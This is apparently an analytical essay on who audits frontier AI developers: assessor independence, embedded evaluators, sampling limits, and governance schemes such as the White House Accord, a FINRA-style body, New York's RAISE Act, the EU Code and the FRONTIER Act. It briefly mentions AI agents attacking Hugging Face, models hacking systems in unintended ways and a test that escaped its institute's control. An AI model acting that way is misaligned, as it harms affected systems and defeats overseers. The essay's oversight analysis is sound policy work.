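Anthropic says that assessors should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which is funded by donations, meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. But it uses the free model access it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Transluce also refuses payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace.

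Operational independence is much harder to achieve. METR can't do this work without the companies' models and records, so even a company that has never paid METR could hurt it by withdrawing access. Adan and colleagues discuss how researchers who depend on company access may avoid findings that could lead a company to deny them access in the future. An assessor could reduce this risk by keeping enough donated money to buy ordinary access, but nobody can buy access to a company's training records.

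People also move between developers and assessors, as METR's founder did. An assessor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who later joins a competitor could take secrets with them. Cooling-off periods, which bar people from switching sides for a set time, address both problems. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. But very few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of these people have worked with the developers, so a long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates.

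Whole organisations can have similar conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has more reason to keep that company's goodwill than any fee would give it.

### How much can six people check?

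Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that regulators send bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

Another concern is the number of assessors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

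Six people can do far more than the earlier trials could. The three Hugging Face investigators had 18 working days between them. Apollo's team, if all six work full time for four months, will have about 500. But finding some problems is much easier than showing that none remain. Suppose that a company has five serious weaknesses and that the assessors have time to examine a tenth of its systems, chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one weakness is

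1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

but their chance of finding all five is only one in 100,000. Good assessors will do better than this, because they know where to look. Even so, a report that describes no problems is of little use unless the assessors explain how much they examined.

Assessors can hand some of the reading to AI, but the Hugging Face investigators found AI unreliable for this. Adding people would help more, but it would require new organisations as well as larger existing ones, because the same few assessors already work for several developers.

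### Who can become an assessor?

At present, each company decides whom to let in. Researchers without an invitation can test only what is public. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people who probe models may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that protect researchers from such consequences if they act in good faith. They would limit this protection to auditors who follow established best practice, so that somebody who caused harm couldn't escape responsibility by calling it research. Embedded assessors can negotiate legal protection in their contracts, so uninvited researchers probably need safe harbours most.

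Geography also affects who gets access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by government AI institutes. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and model access. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. In one joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Their evidence comes from published documents, which may leave out some of what each institute did.

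Adan and colleagues ask whether assessors can choose what to assess without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model to the next, and try to break a model without risking their access. None of the five arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic passes all four tests, though METR's at Anthropic comes closest. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. It plans to continue its fully public research and to support wider access for other researchers.

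## Who sets the rules for testing: accords, industry bodies and laws

Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outsiders in to carry out the embedded assessments, and either company could stop inviting them. Several other arrangements, some in force and some only proposed, would take part of that choice away from developers. The table lists arrangements roughly by how much they leave to the industry, from most to least.

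| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who checks the results | Who sees them | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each developer | An internal team and an outside auditor that the developer hires | A committee of the company's board | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
| Standards body, as first proposed | The body's experts | The body, under government supervision | Not settled | Possibly a slowdown |
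| New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | No outside assessor required | The public sees the safety framework, and the state gets incident reports | Fines |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Each developer, to the Code's standards | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Fines or limits on the model |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Licensed verifiers, using their own methods | The same verifiers | The public sees information about the models | Penalties, or suspension if a catastrophe is imminent |

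### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

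Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
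- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company that planned to review its agents' activity once a month, and did so, could pass, even though a monthly review would have missed the whole attack on Hugging Face.

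The Accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, names no auditors and has no technical standards for what auditors should test (The National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

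Wheeler is right about the text, but the Accord may still matter. In signing it, six large developers accepted in writing that a company's managers shouldn't be the only people who check its controls, and that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. A company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord could also face a consumer protection lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

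The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) identifies the task force as the unit led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

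The timing is awkward because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, so it may be able to meet the first deadline with work already under way. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed that standards are needed for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If the Forum writes those standards, the developers' own joint body will decide what their auditors look for.

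### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that gets most of its money from the securities industry, but its power comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and can demand their records. It can fine or expel firms and bar individuals from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

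Hassabis's proposal keeps FINRA's industry funding and government supervision. The staff would be independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would test the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. In this respect it would go further than FINRA, which mostly regulates how firms behave and doesn't test every product before they sell it.

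The version that the companies are discussing may be weaker. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). One person familiar with the talks told CNN that they would continue with or without the Trump administration. ETV Bharat's report that month described a body outside government control that might start by early 2027. Such a body would be funded like FINRA but would lack its authority. Developers could avoid testing by never joining, or leave if they disliked a result. Even in the American nuclear industry, where a regulator stood behind the operators' peer inspections, one plant ignored years of criticism.

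Meta seems likely to stay out. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call over the summer. Around the same time, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, which would be closer to the original design. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had not reached a consensus on what the standards should be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the company would have more to share "in the next months".

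Smaller developers worry instead that large ones will use safety standards to limit competition. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His worry is reasonable, although he has other reasons to dislike their standards, since he competes with these companies and Cohere's safety framework scored only 8% in SaferAI's review. If a required set of tests costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on testing, while one with $100 million spends 5%. The large companies could therefore sincerely support a rule that also removed some of their competitors.

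Competition law is another reason to involve the government. When rival companies agree to delay their products, regulators may treat the agreement as illegal collusion, whatever its purpose. A law that authorised an industry body and placed it under government supervision could reduce this risk.

The companies had already offered at a G7 meeting to share oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society also helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. Including them would answer much of Gomez's objection, because they don't gain from keeping small companies out.

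### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These rules make it harder for a company to hide an accident or quietly ignore its own policy. They do little to prevent weak tests, because the developer still chooses the tests and does not need an outsider to check them. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

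The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to developers that don't sign.

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

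- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks for the risk in question.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

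Both exceptions are sensible. Retesting a slightly altered model would waste the time of scarce experts, and a rule that nobody could satisfy would be useless. But the first exception can carry an old mistake forward, as in Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. If the outside evaluators missed a danger in the earlier model, the developer can use their error as a reason not to invite them back. A developer could qualify for the second exception by making an unattractive offer. If it offered two weeks of access to a heavily filtered model, good evaluators might not reply, and its honest search would excuse it from the test.

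Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission can therefore act on a bad test result even if the developer disputes it, which nobody can do under the Accord or New York's law.

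### Yearly audits and licensed verifiers

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Unlike the EU Code, it makes no exception for developers that can't find an evaluator. Yearly audits can establish whether a company followed its own procedures and kept honest records, but they are too infrequent to assess each new model.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who could audit AI systems. One of them, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help a developer's customers find out whether anyone else had complained about its auditor, but being listed wouldn't show that an auditor was competent.

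SB 813 was a more ambitious bill. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but they would also expect to pay for less of the harm their models cause, which would help make risky releases more profitable. The bargain is a good one if certification is strict, but lenient certification could leave the public with more dangerous models and less compensation. California's approach may still change, since a group of experts there was due to report in November 2026.

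The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a national licensing system for outside assessors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, and its requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department official would license the reviewers, and that the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal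 penalties.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this kind of licensing, argues that licensing avoids fixing one testing method in law. Competing verifiers would develop their own methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

This is a good answer to the problem of outdated rules, but if developers can choose their verifier, lenient verifiers will tend to get more business. The threat of losing a licence did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

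Revoking licences after bad outcomes is also a weak deterrent when the outcome is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of five years without one is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95% for the strict verifier

0.98⁵ ≈ 90% for the lenient one

After five years, both verifiers would probably have perfect records, so the government couldn't tell from them which licence to revoke. It would need to recheck the verifiers' work, as Gujarat eventually did, and assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose.

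The power to suspend a company has a similar weakness, because by the time officials can show that a catastrophe is imminent, they may have little time to prevent it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps much earlier. Requiring a safety case before release would also help, because officials would not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

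On 17 September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said several AI bills could be combined in time for a December vote. The office of Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the bill with him, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A single national rule would spare developers from conflicting demands. But if Congress weakened the FRONTIER Act and kept the part that overrides state laws, the Illinois audits might never begin and nothing as strong would replace them.

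### Should the industry or the government decide?

The case for leaving the rules to industry rests on speed, expertise and innovation. A company can change a test the day after it finds a flaw, while Congress may take years to change a law. Obernolte called the progress of his own legislation "a frustratingly slow process". Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. Brookings reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, made the same argument in 2023, saying that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather let the companies define reasonable boundaries. The Trump administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has said that strong regulation would drive the companies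 into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

The argument from speed is a good reason not to write test questions into a law, but a much weaker reason not to have a law at all, because legislators can require testing and leave the methods to people who can update them, as the EU and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have tried to do. The worry about innovation is most serious for small developers, and lawmakers can exempt them or ask less of them. For companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the main drawback of testing is probably delay, and their leaders have called for a slower pace.

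Unlike a voluntary body, a public authority can require tests of a company that would never have invited them, publish results the company wants to keep private, and stop a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes part of the case for a public role, arguing that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological and chemical weapons. These capabilities matter for the quality of tests as well as their enforcement. For example, OpenAI's biology tests rest on a hypothesis about what stops would-be attackers, and intelligence agencies may know whether it is right.

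The best objection is that governments often lack the people to use such powers well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, even if the model did badly, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. If, for example, developers released 24 frontier models a year and CAISI had enough staff to finish only 15 evaluations on time, the other nine could reach the public without a completed evaluation.

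Governments can fix some of this with money. Hassabis wants industry to pay for most of his standards body so that it can hire excellent staff and run large tests. A compulsory fee on developers could also fund a public institute. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that public testers can do this work well. When it tested Astra, it found behaviour that OpenAI's headline result did not reveal. But public testers need supervision too, since the institute lost control of one of its own tests in July.

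Government control also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more or that officials will act. In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit a new model for federal review up to 30 days before release, but the government has not published which models qualify or how the review works. Smaller AI companies have complained about this secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so an official in his administration who had the power to suspend a developer might be very reluctant to use it. A law can reduce both problems by setting a deadline for publishing results and stating in advance which results must delay a release.
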